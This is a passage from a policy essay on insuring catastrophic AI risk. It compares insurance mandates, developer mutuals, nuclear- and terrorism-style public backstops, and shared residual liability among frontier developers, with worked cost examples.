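Safety research is also expensive to start and easy for rivals to copy, so each developer does too little of it. An insurer that covered the whole industry would keep more of the benefit, because it would save money when a technique prevented an accident at any developer. Trout expects such an insurer to fund work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and on testing models for dangerous abilities. He doesn't expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI, which wouldn't make the models it already covers safer.

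Developers share a reputation too, and each would prefer its competitors to pay for protecting it. Good intentions aren't enough, because if several well-meaning founders each judge whether a powerful system is safe to release, one who is too optimistic can cause a disaster. The chance of such a mistake rises with the number of founders, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Trout thinks a mutual would help because it comes close to letting competitors vote on one another's behaviour.

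But an industry can also protect its reputation by keeping damaging information quiet. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did. Trout takes this to show that the operators had recognised a common interest, though here the interest was in stopping the disclosures.

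Overconfidence adds to the problem. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and young companies that have never had a disaster are prone to do the same. The developer willing to move fastest is also likely to underestimate the danger most. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has overvalued the prize. Insurers are partly protected against such overconfidence because they charge more when a risk is uncertain, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred.

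Trout is less sure that developers expect to be rescued. A developer could hope for a bailout, or for cheaper help such as emergency services, relief for victims and favourable loans. But a disaster might instead turn the public and the government against the industry, and he accepts that a developer can't fully expect both rescue and a backlash. He looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the government gave the companies responsible little help that they did not repay.

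### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve little with one that he thinks would work.

| Feature | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Losses covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes only |
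| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for weapons of mass destruction, failure of critical infrastructure or systemic harm from AI agents |
| Who may sell the policy | Any insurer, including a pure captive | Only highly rated insurers, and no pure captives |
| Likely supplier | Several competing specialist insurers | One mutual or joint underwriting association |

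The broad mandate would be easy to satisfy because specialist insurers would compete to sell $100 million policies. They can afford to lose that much, so they would mostly wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would spread their attention over many customers and exclude the worst catastrophes wherever the law let them. Even if the law prohibited those exclusions, Trout doubts that insurers would set up an organisation devoted to catastrophic risks. One insider told him to expect a working group at best, and at worst an extra task for someone already busy.

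Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have too much money at stake to wait for claims, and few enough customers to study each one closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million already get disproportionate attention.

The bar on pure captives, which insure only their owners, closes the most obvious loophole. Without it, only the richest developers could meet the mandate, because nobody would sell smaller ones a policy. A captive also has less reason than other insurers to protect its financial rating, because it has no outside customers to lose. Trout suggests accepting only insurers whose financial strength is rated A or higher by the rating agency AM Best. That should make it harder for developers to persuade their insurer to charge too little.

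Developers could get around the bar through fronting, a common practice in which a licensed insurer issues a policy and then passes nearly all the risk to the customer's own captive through reinsurance. A developer could then hold a policy from a highly rated insurer that kept almost none of the risk. The law would therefore have to limit how much of the risk an insurer can pass back to the developer, as well as who can issue the policy.

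### The price of $2 billion of cover

Trout expects a ceiling of about $500 million on catastrophic cover, and reports that a few insurers might sell it below that level for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5% of their limits, so even the low end of his range is twelve times the top of the cyber range.

An insurer that charges 10% of the coverage limit each year collects the full limit in ten years. Ignoring expenses and investment income, it would break even if the customer caused one total loss a decade. Insurers may charge this much because they can't estimate the risk, rather than because they think a catastrophe is that likely.

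Trout gives no quoted price for $2 billion of cover, but at the same rates it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That would have been 6% to 10% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), which he put at about $2 billion in 2025. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that the annualised figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The premium would be 0.2% to 0.3% of that, or roughly one day's revenue.

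The premium would exceed the entire annual revenue of a smaller developer such as Cohere, a Canadian start-up whose annualised revenue Trout put at about $100 million in 2025. This is a good reason to apply the requirement only to frontier companies. If legislators wanted to include smaller ones, Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with the scale of their activity.

### The mutual and the threat behind it

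Requiring insurance that no one will sell would amount to a ban, so Trout wants the government to offer developers a choice. They can form a mutual, with official approval and some protection from antitrust law. If they fail to agree, the government can make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association. The association would cost developers more, and Trout thinks it would probably invest less in preventing accidents, but he still considers it an excellent second best.

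Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, which Trout regards as useful. An insurer with competitors can pay for a customer's safety improvements and then lose that customer to a rival that offers a lower premium because the risk has fallen. A monopolist would keep the benefit of the improvements, and developers couldn't leave a strict insurer for a lenient one.

However, if $200 million is about a day's revenue for a company like Anthropic, the threat of doubling the price would not worry it very much. Insurers have more to fear from the association, because the government would force them to cover a risk they had refused. The best reason for developers to choose the mutual would be that they could help run it, but that is also the main reason to be suspicious of it.

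The mutual would need capital as well as premiums to start. Suppose five developers join, each paying $150 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The mutual would collect $750 million in its first year, so if one member caused a $2 billion loss that year, it would be $1.25 billion short. An initial contribution of $250 million from each member would fill the gap, and the largest developers could easily afford it. A flaw shared by several members' models could cost much more. A new insurer would also have no record to show a rating agency, so it would need plenty of capital to earn an A rating.

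Developers would therefore provide most of the money that outside insurers refuse to risk. The mutual could buy some reinsurance, and perhaps more as the market matures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It says catastrophic risk from frontier models will probably still need purpose-built instruments, such as a developers' mutual.

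### How shipowners and law firms insure themselves

Shipowners faced a similar shortage in the nineteenth century. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, recounts that a British law of 1854 exposed them to large new claims for injuries to crew and passengers and for damage to other people's property. Marine insurers didn't want to cover these claims, so in 1855 a group of shipowners formed a club to cover one another. The twelve major protection and indemnity clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

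Members of a club pay into a common fund. Shipowners sit on the board and set the strategy, while professional managers assess risks and advise members on avoiding losses. Members must train their crews and meet safety and environmental rules, or the club can charge them more or refuse to cover them. According to Afroze, the clubs share any claim above $10 million, and for 2025–26 they jointly bought reinsurance for claims up to $3.1 billion each. They have also agreed to share losses beyond that, up to about $9 billion.

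Mutuals can therefore support limits larger than $2 billion. But the clubs insure thousands of ships, few of which are ever in the same storm, and they have 170 years of claims to learn from. Five frontier developers could not spread losses nearly as well. Afroze instead proposes AI pools for whole sectors, beginning with finance, health care and human resources. Companies that sell or use AI on a large scale would have to join. These pools would resemble the clubs more closely because they would have many more members and ordinary claims than a frontier mutual.

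Large American law firms are a closer match in some ways, because they insure one another while competing for the same clients. The best-known example is the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which a group of firms founded in 1979 to cover malpractice claims. Member firms own it and put partners in charge of preventing claims, and the society's lawyers advise them. A firm that misses a conflict of interest can cost its competitors money, so they have a reason to care how it checks for conflicts. Trout counts law firms' mutuals among the successes of insurers acting as regulators, and says peer pressure can enforce standards very efficiently. But the society, too, has far more members than a frontier AI mutual would.

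American developers could form such an insurer under existing law. Liability cover became scarce and expensive in the mid-1980s, and Congress responded with the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986. It lets businesses with similar liabilities set up an insurer called a risk retention group, which is the form the law firms' society uses. A group licensed in just one state can insure members across the country, because the Act overrides most of the other states' insurance rules. Its policyholders must own it, and it can't exclude a company solely to give its members a competitive advantage over that company.

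The Act has drawbacks for catastrophic risk. When an ordinary licensed insurer fails, a state guaranty fund usually pays part of what it owed, but these funds do not cover risk retention groups. If a catastrophe bankrupted an AI group, victims could seek compensation only from the developer. The Act also does not replace a mandate, because it does not require anyone to join a group, and a developer that disliked its group's safety conditions could leave unless a separate law required it to be insured.

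### What the insurance would add

The strongest reason to doubt the plan is that the companies it binds can already pay $2 billion. Anthropic alone has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's calculation. Its victims could therefore collect in full for $2 billion of harm without insurance, and the policy would pay only 0.4% of a $500 billion loss. The cover would also slightly weaken the company's own reason to be careful, so almost all the benefit must come from supervision.

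Trout largely agrees. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. In his account, the insurer matters because its incentives are different. It isn't racing anyone to build a better model, and a $2 billion loss that is small for Alphabet could cripple an insurer that covers only a few developers. Insurance regulators would start to intervene as the insurer's capital fell.

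The same thought experiment weakens another of Trout's arguments, that even crude premiums, based on little more than a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would slow the race by making developers pay now for possible future disasters. If $80 billion in reserve would not change a founder's behaviour, a $200 million premium would not either. With premiums at 10% of the limit, the mandate would need a limit of about $32 billion to take even 5% of Anthropic's revenue. That is more cover than Trout thinks commercial insurers can provide for any company.

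An insurer would therefore have to rely on the conditions it attached to the policy. It might demand outside tests before a release, tighter security around a model in training, or defences against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. Because the developer could not lawfully operate without cover, the insurer would in effect be issuing licences, and the developer would have to take its demands seriously even though the premium was trivial.

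A mandate to carry cover has real force only if the government punishes developers that operate without it. A fine of a few million dollars would be too small, because it would be less than the premium. The insurer must also be willing to refuse or suspend cover, even though this would halt one of the most valuable companies in the world. If the insurer is a mutual, the other members would gain business from the halt, and the excluded company would probably sue. The mutual could defend its decision much more easily if it applied written conditions equally to every member than if it relied on a judgement about one competitor.

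The people who are most confident in this kind of supervision also have a commercial interest in it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover and safety certification. Trout did the research before he joined, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and another nonprofit. His preferred mandate would not obviously benefit his employer, because it would give catastrophic cover to a monopoly, and he opposes compulsory cover for the routine risks that start-ups already insure. But a government that relied on insurers to govern AI would lend credibility to AI insurance and certification, and would probably increase demand for audits and standards.

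### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a special liability rule for Critical AI Occurrences, events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or the infrastructure affected. Developers' liability for them would be strict, exclusive and limited, as it is for American nuclear operators.

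Strict liability matters more if one insurer covers the whole industry. In negligence cases, courts often compare the defendant's precautions with those of similar companies. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer could then keep claims down by making every developer meet the usual standard while doing nothing to raise it. A better safety technique might cost the insurer money, because any policyholder that had not yet adopted it would look negligent. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for an accident whether or not the developer was negligent, so it gains from techniques that prevent accidents. Trout's plan also needs strict liability because it creates a monopoly insurer.

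Exclusive liability makes better use of scarce insurance. If an AI agent brought down a power grid, victims might sue the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the utility that used it. Each would want its own policy, and insurers would have to set money aside for several policies that might all pay out for the same blackout. If only the developer can be liable, insurers can put all of that money behind one policy. The rule could also protect insurers from lawsuits. Trout notes that courts can hold an insurer liable for safety services it provides to a customer, which gives it a reason to provide fewer.

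The drawback is that everyone else has less financial reason to be careful. A utility that caused a blackout by connecting an untested agent to its control room would owe nothing to the people who lost power. Trout replies that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that users can do less as models become more autonomous. This is convincing when a model escapes from its developer's laboratory, but less convincing when a customer ignores the developer's warnings. The definition of a critical occurrence would therefore have to be narrow. Legislators could also let the developer recover money from a reckless customer, though this would complicate the rule.

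The $200 billion cap is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. Trout argued that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above $200 billion would be unlikely to make developers more careful. He wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay, so that it would not weaken the developer's incentives. It is plausible that $200 billion meets that condition for a start-up, but the largest technology companies have market values in the trillions, and the cap could protect assets they would otherwise stand to lose. To keep their incentives intact, legislators would have to set the cap much higher or leave it out.

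A $2 billion policy leaves most of a very large loss uninsured, whether or not liability is capped. The developer would have to pay the rest until it reached the cap or ran out of money, and victims would bear what remained unless the government paid.

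## The case for a public guarantee behind private cover

A mutual and its members could pay for a $2 billion accident, but a $60 billion one might exhaust their funds. Supporters of a public guarantee think the government would pay for much of such a disaster even without a guarantee, so they want it to decide in advance how much it will pay, who must pay before it, and what it gets in return. The United States has two schemes that do some of this, one for nuclear accidents and one for terrorist attacks. Proposals for AI borrow from both, although the nuclear scheme protects the companies that cause accidents and the terrorism scheme protects insurers.

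### Why private capital runs out

An insurer must be able to pay its claims in a very bad year, and correlated losses make that year far worse than the average one. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a $10 million policy and a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $1 billion, and will very rarely pay more than $1.3 billion. Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and once in a hundred years a flaw in it causes every one of them a total loss. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $100 billion.

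Investors have to keep that $100 billion available. If they want 5% a year for putting it at risk, the cost is $5 billion a year, five times the expected claims. Few customers would pay a premium that high, so insurers offer less cover or none. The example somewhat exaggerates the concentration of the AI market, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues include the independence of losses among six tests of insurability, and place some of the AI risks that strain these tests entirely outside conventional private insurance.

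Insurers could also lose money on their investments just when claims arrive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's release to the leading AI-related companies. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI would therefore hurt even an insurer that had never sold an AI policy.

A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from taxes over decades, so it doesn't have to keep the money ready. This makes it better suited than any insurer to cover a loss that is rare and enormous. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments are judgment-proof too if the disaster is human extinction.

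Supporters also want a guarantee to prevent the further economic damage that can follow a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. It attributes most of the rest to frightened consumers. Insurers added to the damage by withdrawing terrorism cover, which grounded airlines whose loans required it. The report warns that an AI catastrophe with only $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if it set off a similar slump. A guarantee could keep insurers in the market, but it would do much less to calm consumers, whose fear caused more of the damage in 2001.

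Britain had the same problem earlier. According to CSIS, reinsurers left the market for terrorism cover after the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993, and the government helped set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer, to keep central London insurable. In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyber terrorism, which is a precedent for extending such a scheme to digital attacks.

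### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to give victims of a nuclear accident a sure source of money and to remove an obstacle to private investment. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain these aims in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The Act makes reactor owners responsible for all nuclear damage to the public. It limits how much they can owe, but in exchange they must accept this responsibility and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

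Ordinary insurance pays first. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most the market will sell. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million a year, or about 0.22% of the limit. Trout's premium range for catastrophic AI cover, 6% to 10% of the limit, is at least 27 times as high.

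If a nuclear accident causes more than $500 million in damage, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, whoever caused it. These contributions are retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after one of them has had a large loss. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, so with 95 reactors taking part, the industry could raise up to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

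The industry's liability ends at $16.3 billion. Congress would have to vote victims any compensation beyond that, and the Act doesn't specify a source for the money. For large reactors, the law commits Congress only to consider whether more relief is needed, so it is generous to describe this top layer as one that the government covers, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does. The government once promised to pay part of these damages itself, but the owners' retrospective premiums later replaced that promise.

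Congress has kept a public guarantee for two other groups. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government pays damages above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers all damages owed by contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident.

The industry layer is untested because no American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. Insurers also responded quickly. By the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave, cover was available to pay their living expenses, and some families later returned money they had not used.

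After a much worse accident, the scheme would pay slowly and might not cover all the damage. The industry pays retrospective premiums in yearly instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor, so it would need more than six years to pay in full. The Congressional Research Service compares the American limits with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the limit would be $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion to Congress.

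The cap also depends on the money available rather than on the harm an accident could do. Each time a reactor leaves the pool, the total available to victims falls by about $166 million. An AI scheme with few members would be much more sensitive to such losses, because a merger between two of five developers could remove a fifth of the industry layer.

### The terrorism model

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 because insurers had pulled back from covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. The programme reinsures insurers, sharing their losses so that they will keep selling policies, but it does not cap anyone's liability.

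Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain how the federal terrorism insurance program divides the cost of an attack between insurers and the government. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers can decline. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on the premiums it collects, and the federal government pays most of the losses above that. The insurer also pays a share of those losses, so it still has a reason to contest inflated claims.

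The percentages come from the statute, which Congress extended in 2019 to the end of 2027 without changing them. An insurer's deductible is 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of further losses and the insurer 20%. Federal payments begin only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for losses above $100 billion a year.

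The programme's $100 billion cap could exclude more than half the losses from a very large terrorist attack. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants in which total losses exceed $240 billion.

Insurers pay no premium in advance for the federal reinsurance. Instead, the Treasury recoups money after the event through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. It must do so when the losses insurers bore themselves are below a threshold set by law. After a larger disaster, it can choose to leave more of the cost with taxpayers.

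The programme covers only attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. It could help with a terrorist cyberattack that used AI, but not with a model that escaped during a test or a faulty update that shut down hospitals. In a comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, finds a similar gap in cyber insurance (FDD, 2026). It argues that terrorism is probably a small part of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and that private reinsurers can't overcome the limits on cyber cover. It wants a separate federal programme of cyber reinsurance.

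### One AI disaster under both models

Suppose a developer releases a faulty update to a model that thousands of businesses use to run their operations. Hospitals, ports and payment companies stop working for days, and the harm comes to $60 billion. The figures that follow are invented, except the percentages and limits taken from the two laws.

A nuclear-style scheme would direct all claims to the developer, whose insurer would pay the first $500 million. Five frontier developers paying $158 million each couldn't raise $15 billion, so suppose the law makes each of them liable for $3 billion instead. With the 5% surcharge, they would pay $15.75 billion in total, and the developer that caused the disaster would pay no more than its rivals. If losses came to $60 billion, the victims would still be short by $43.75 billion, which only Congress could provide.

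A terrorism-style scheme would start from the victims' own insurance. Suppose some of the businesses had declined the cover, so that only $40 billion of the harm was insured, and the insurers had collected $50 billion in relevant premiums the year before. Their deductibles would then total $10 billion. The government would pay $24 billion of the remaining $30 billion and the insurers $6 billion, bringing the insurers' total to $16 billion. If the threshold for recoupment were $30 billion, the Treasury would have to recover at least the $14 billion difference.

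| Who bears the $60 billion at first | Nuclear model | Terrorism model |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $16 billion |
| Five developers together | $15.75 billion | nothing |
| Federal government | nothing promised | $24 billion, partly recovered later |
| Victims | $43.75 billion | $20 billion |

The nuclear model looks worse for victims mostly because of its cap. Without the cap, victims could pursue the developer for the rest of their losses, and a company with $131 billion on hand, as thezvi found Anthropic to have, might be able to pay. A cap of about $16 billion would protect the developer from a bill it could afford and leave victims or taxpayers with the cost. The limit on yearly instalments would also favour developers unnecessarily. At the nuclear pace, each developer would pay about $470 million a year, less than three days of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Reuters reported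 in the summer of 2026.

The terrorism model has a different weakness. It was designed for disasters caused by people who are dead, in hiding or penniless, so Congress had little reason to make them pay. In the AI example, a rich company causes the disaster but contributes nothing through the programme, while any business that buys commercial insurance pays the surcharge. The uninsured victims could still sue the developer, and insurers that had paid claims might try to recover their money from it. Legislators drafting an AI version would have to decide whether the government could also recover its money from the developer. If it could not, taxpayers and other companies' customers would pay for the developer's mistake.

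### Layered schemes for AI

*Reinsuring AI*, a working paper by Stetler (2025), proposes combining the two models in three tiers. Frontier developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme ones. Stetler also draws on federal crop and flood insurance and on medical malpractice, and argues that the government could stabilise the market this way without licensing AI models in advance. Developers would have to meet eligibility criteria, which regulators could tighten as the technology changed.

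The middle tier would be a pool for recurring losses, whereas reactor owners pay into the nuclear industry's layer only after a very bad accident. The nuclear arrangement gives each owner a reason to worry about the worst operator. The pool would instead spread the cost of ordinary mistakes, which insurers can already handle. After a catastrophe, the government might have to pay most of the bill once the developer's private policy ran out. The scheme would be stronger if developers also owed large retrospective premiums before any federal money became available.

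CSIS makes that order of payment its main principle. Under its September 2026 plan, federal money would pay only after the industry's capital was used up, so that developers and insurers would keep a reason to prevent losses. The plan suggests roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and credits both figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In its discussion of backstops, however, that report gives $500 million and $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, and it labels the proportions in its diagram for AI as illustrative. Neither document therefore calculates how large an AI scheme's layers should be.

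Under the CSIS plan, Congress would prepare the backstop now but not put it into effect until a national database of AI incidents provides enough information about losses. Congress would first learn which losses insurers can't cover, and might find that it doesn't need a backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against waiting, because insurers that discover an unpriced risk in the middle of a catastrophe will rush to exclude it.

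Incident data will resolve less of this disagreement than CSIS hopes. Thousands of reports of faulty refunds and invented medical codes would help insurers price routine policies, but they would be little help in estimating the chance of a $60 billion failure. Better evidence would come from such a failure itself, which is what the backstop is meant to cover. Congress could reasonably wait for data before setting the size of the layers, but it has less reason to wait before defining which events would count.

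That definition is harder for AI than for nuclear power. CSIS notes that about a hundred reactors are at known sites under one federal regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. A faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. Reddy adds, in a blog essay on the nuclear precedent, that harm to victims is easy to trace to a reactor failure, whereas a model's contribution to a biological attack might pass through several people.

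CSIS therefore wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites the dispute over about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who claimed that a war exclusion applied to damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An AI backstop with a vague trigger could leave victims waiting as long for payment.

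### Who in the industry has asked for one

The Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried says some unnamed "industry officials" have called for a federal liability backstop. The clearest support from named people is in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which describes public backstops as one of four possible ways to cover catastrophic AI risk. Its 37 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and one employee each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

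The report states that its authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it and do not speak for their employers, so this falls well short of a request from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, with a guarantee, insurers could sell policies without risking ruin, brokers would have more cover to arrange, and developers could show investors a limit to their losses. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has no such commercial interest, has also proposed the nuclear industry as a model. But according to CSIS, he wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance so that insurers will scrutinise them, which supports the lower layers rather than a guarantee.

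### China's use of insurance to speed adoption

Governments can also expand insurance to get companies to use a technology sooner. On 2 March 2026, four Chinese government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. CSIS reports that the guidelines prioritise AI alongside fields such as semiconductors, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The guidelines call for specialised insurance policies and a national system of reserves to support them, with pilot zones around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area in the south.

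Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the Chinese insurance industry as a whole. That growth came before the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that they work. PICC, the country's largest property and casualty insurer, already sells a policy for routine risks, covering claims that AI-generated content has infringed intellectual property, used someone's likeness or damaged a reputation. As CSIS describes them, the guidelines are meant to make businesses more confident about adopting AI, and they do not set out who would pay for a catastrophe.

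The Chinese state controls PICC, so a loss large enough to threaten the company would become a public problem even without a written guarantee. CSIS sees a competitive threat in this arrangement, because American companies may have to adopt AI uninsured while Chinese companies get help, though it does not want the United States to copy it. The argument could push Congress towards a generous backstop, since cheap cover would speed adoption most, but such a backstop would also give insurers the least reason to demand precautions.

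### Does a guarantee subsidise danger?

Critics of Price-Anderson call it an unjustified subsidy that spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that it gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service reports both positions but does not estimate the size of the subsidy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the scheme has made a modest profit for the government, which has charged fees and never had to pay for a large reactor accident. But a guarantee can be valuable to the company that holds it even if the government never pays out, just as fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner whose house never burns down.

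The benefit of the liability cap is hard to quantify because it depends on how likely an accident is. As a rough illustration, suppose an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of harm, about the cost of Fukushima. The industry would owe $16.3 billion, and the cap would spare it the other $73.7 billion. If the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 100,000, the cap is worth about $0.7 million a year per reactor, which is less than the insurance premium for a single-reactor site. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cap is worth about $7 million a year, or nearly seven times the premium. Engineers could still disagree by that much after decades of studying reactors, and the range would be far wider for frontier AI.

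A nuclear-style cap on liability can remove a developer's incentive to take care and the industry's incentive to supervise itself. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of the $60 billion software disaster, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that risk, preventing $300 million of expected harm. An uninsured developer rich enough to pay the damages would buy the precaution if its liability were uncapped. Under the nuclear-style scheme, the developer would owe only its own $3.15 billion, so the precaution would save it about $16 million a year and it would refuse. Even if all five developers and the insurer decided together, they would save only about $81 million a year, which is still less than the precaution costs.

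Nuclear operators have another reason to be careful, which makes their liability cap less dangerous. A severe accident destroys the operator's own reactor, and the NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise the reactor and clean up the site. An AI disaster could leave the developer's data centres undamaged and its model still usable. The developer could lose customers or be banned, but these losses are less certain than the loss of a reactor.

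There is less agreement about the terrorism programme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS repeats the warning and prefers the nuclear model for that reason. Carpenter and colleagues are more favourable, arguing that insurers' deductibles and the later surcharges encourage them to price the risk properly. They also cite findings by the Congressional Research Service and the Treasury that private terrorism insurance has become stronger under the programme. Both accounts could be true, because a subsidy can revive a market and still make its customers less careful. The same subsidy would probably do more damage in AI, because a frontier developer has far more control over how it tests a model than a building owner has over whether terrorists attack.

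CSIS argues that its proposed backstop would cost nothing if AI turned out to be insurable, because it would never pay out. The federal government would spend nothing in that case, but if the promise made developers less careful, it would raise the risk of an accident as soon as they started to rely on it.

### Fees, recoupment, retained losses and conditions

The government could charge developers for the guarantee. In the example, guaranteeing the missing $43.75 billion would have an expected cost of $437.5 million a year. If the government charged that amount and halved it when the developer took the precaution, the developer would save about $219 million a year, more than twice what the precaution costs. But the fee must fall when a developer takes more care. Trout found that the nuclear indemnity fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could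 not reduce it by running the plant more safely. He proposes basing fees on estimates of each developer's risk.

Recoupment can make developers pay after a disaster, so no one has to guess the risk beforehand. For this to work, the money would have to be owed by developers rather than by everyone who buys commercial insurance. If developers repaid everything over ten or twenty years, the government would in effect be lending to them so that victims could be paid at once, and the subsidy would be small. This works only as long as the developers survive. If a disaster destroyed demand for AI, they would have no customers and might be unable to repay the Treasury.

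High retained losses are the simplest protection. The government could refuse to pay anything until the responsible developer had used up its own assets and the rest of the industry had contributed. Like the late-starting insurance that Weil prefers, such a guarantee would keep all of the developer's assets at risk. It could also help victims without capping liability, since the government can promise to pay them and still pursue the company. But it would be hard to pass politically because developers would have little reason to lobby for it. A start-up would gain almost nothing from it, and a rich developer would gain even less.

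A government can also refuse to guarantee a developer that doesn't meet its conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests requiring security measures, disclosure, and contributions to programmes that deal with disruption from AI. It adds that officials could run classified tests that private evaluators can't, to see whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and give insurers summary scores. The Department of Energy has relied on conditions of this kind for its nuclear contractors. It pays for all their liability, which should leave them very little financial reason to avoid accidents. But it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. However, a regulator that could write and enforce such rules for AI might be able to impose them without offering a guarantee.

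Trout would also include an expiry date, or a schedule that moved more of the cost to private companies as they became able to bear it. The nuclear scheme made such a transfer for large reactors, where the owners' contributions replaced the government's share. But Congress, which passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help a new industry get started, has extended its expiry date five times, most recently to 2065.

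## Proposals to make other developers, investors or a government fee cover the largest losses

Under a public guarantee, taxpayers bear whatever the developers don't repay. Three proposals would raise the money elsewhere. Benjamin Gil Friedman, an American law student, would make the surviving developers pay what a bankrupt one cannot. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil would sell the risk to investors. Trout's 2024 plan would charge developers a fee before each large training run, including for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

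### Billing the surviving developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty funds, which use other insurers' money to pay a failed insurer's policyholders. Reactor owners, by contrast, owe retrospective premiums even if the owner responsible for the accident could pay the damages itself.

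Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses similar formulas to set each bank's contribution.

Suppose developer A causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion, so four rivals must pay the other $200 billion. Under a formula invented for this example, each rival's share of the bill is the average of its share of the four rivals' computing power and its share of their AI revenue.

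| Developer | Share of computing power | Share of AI revenue | Average | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 50% | 45% | $90 billion |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | $60 billion |
| D | 20% | 10% | 15% | $30 billion |
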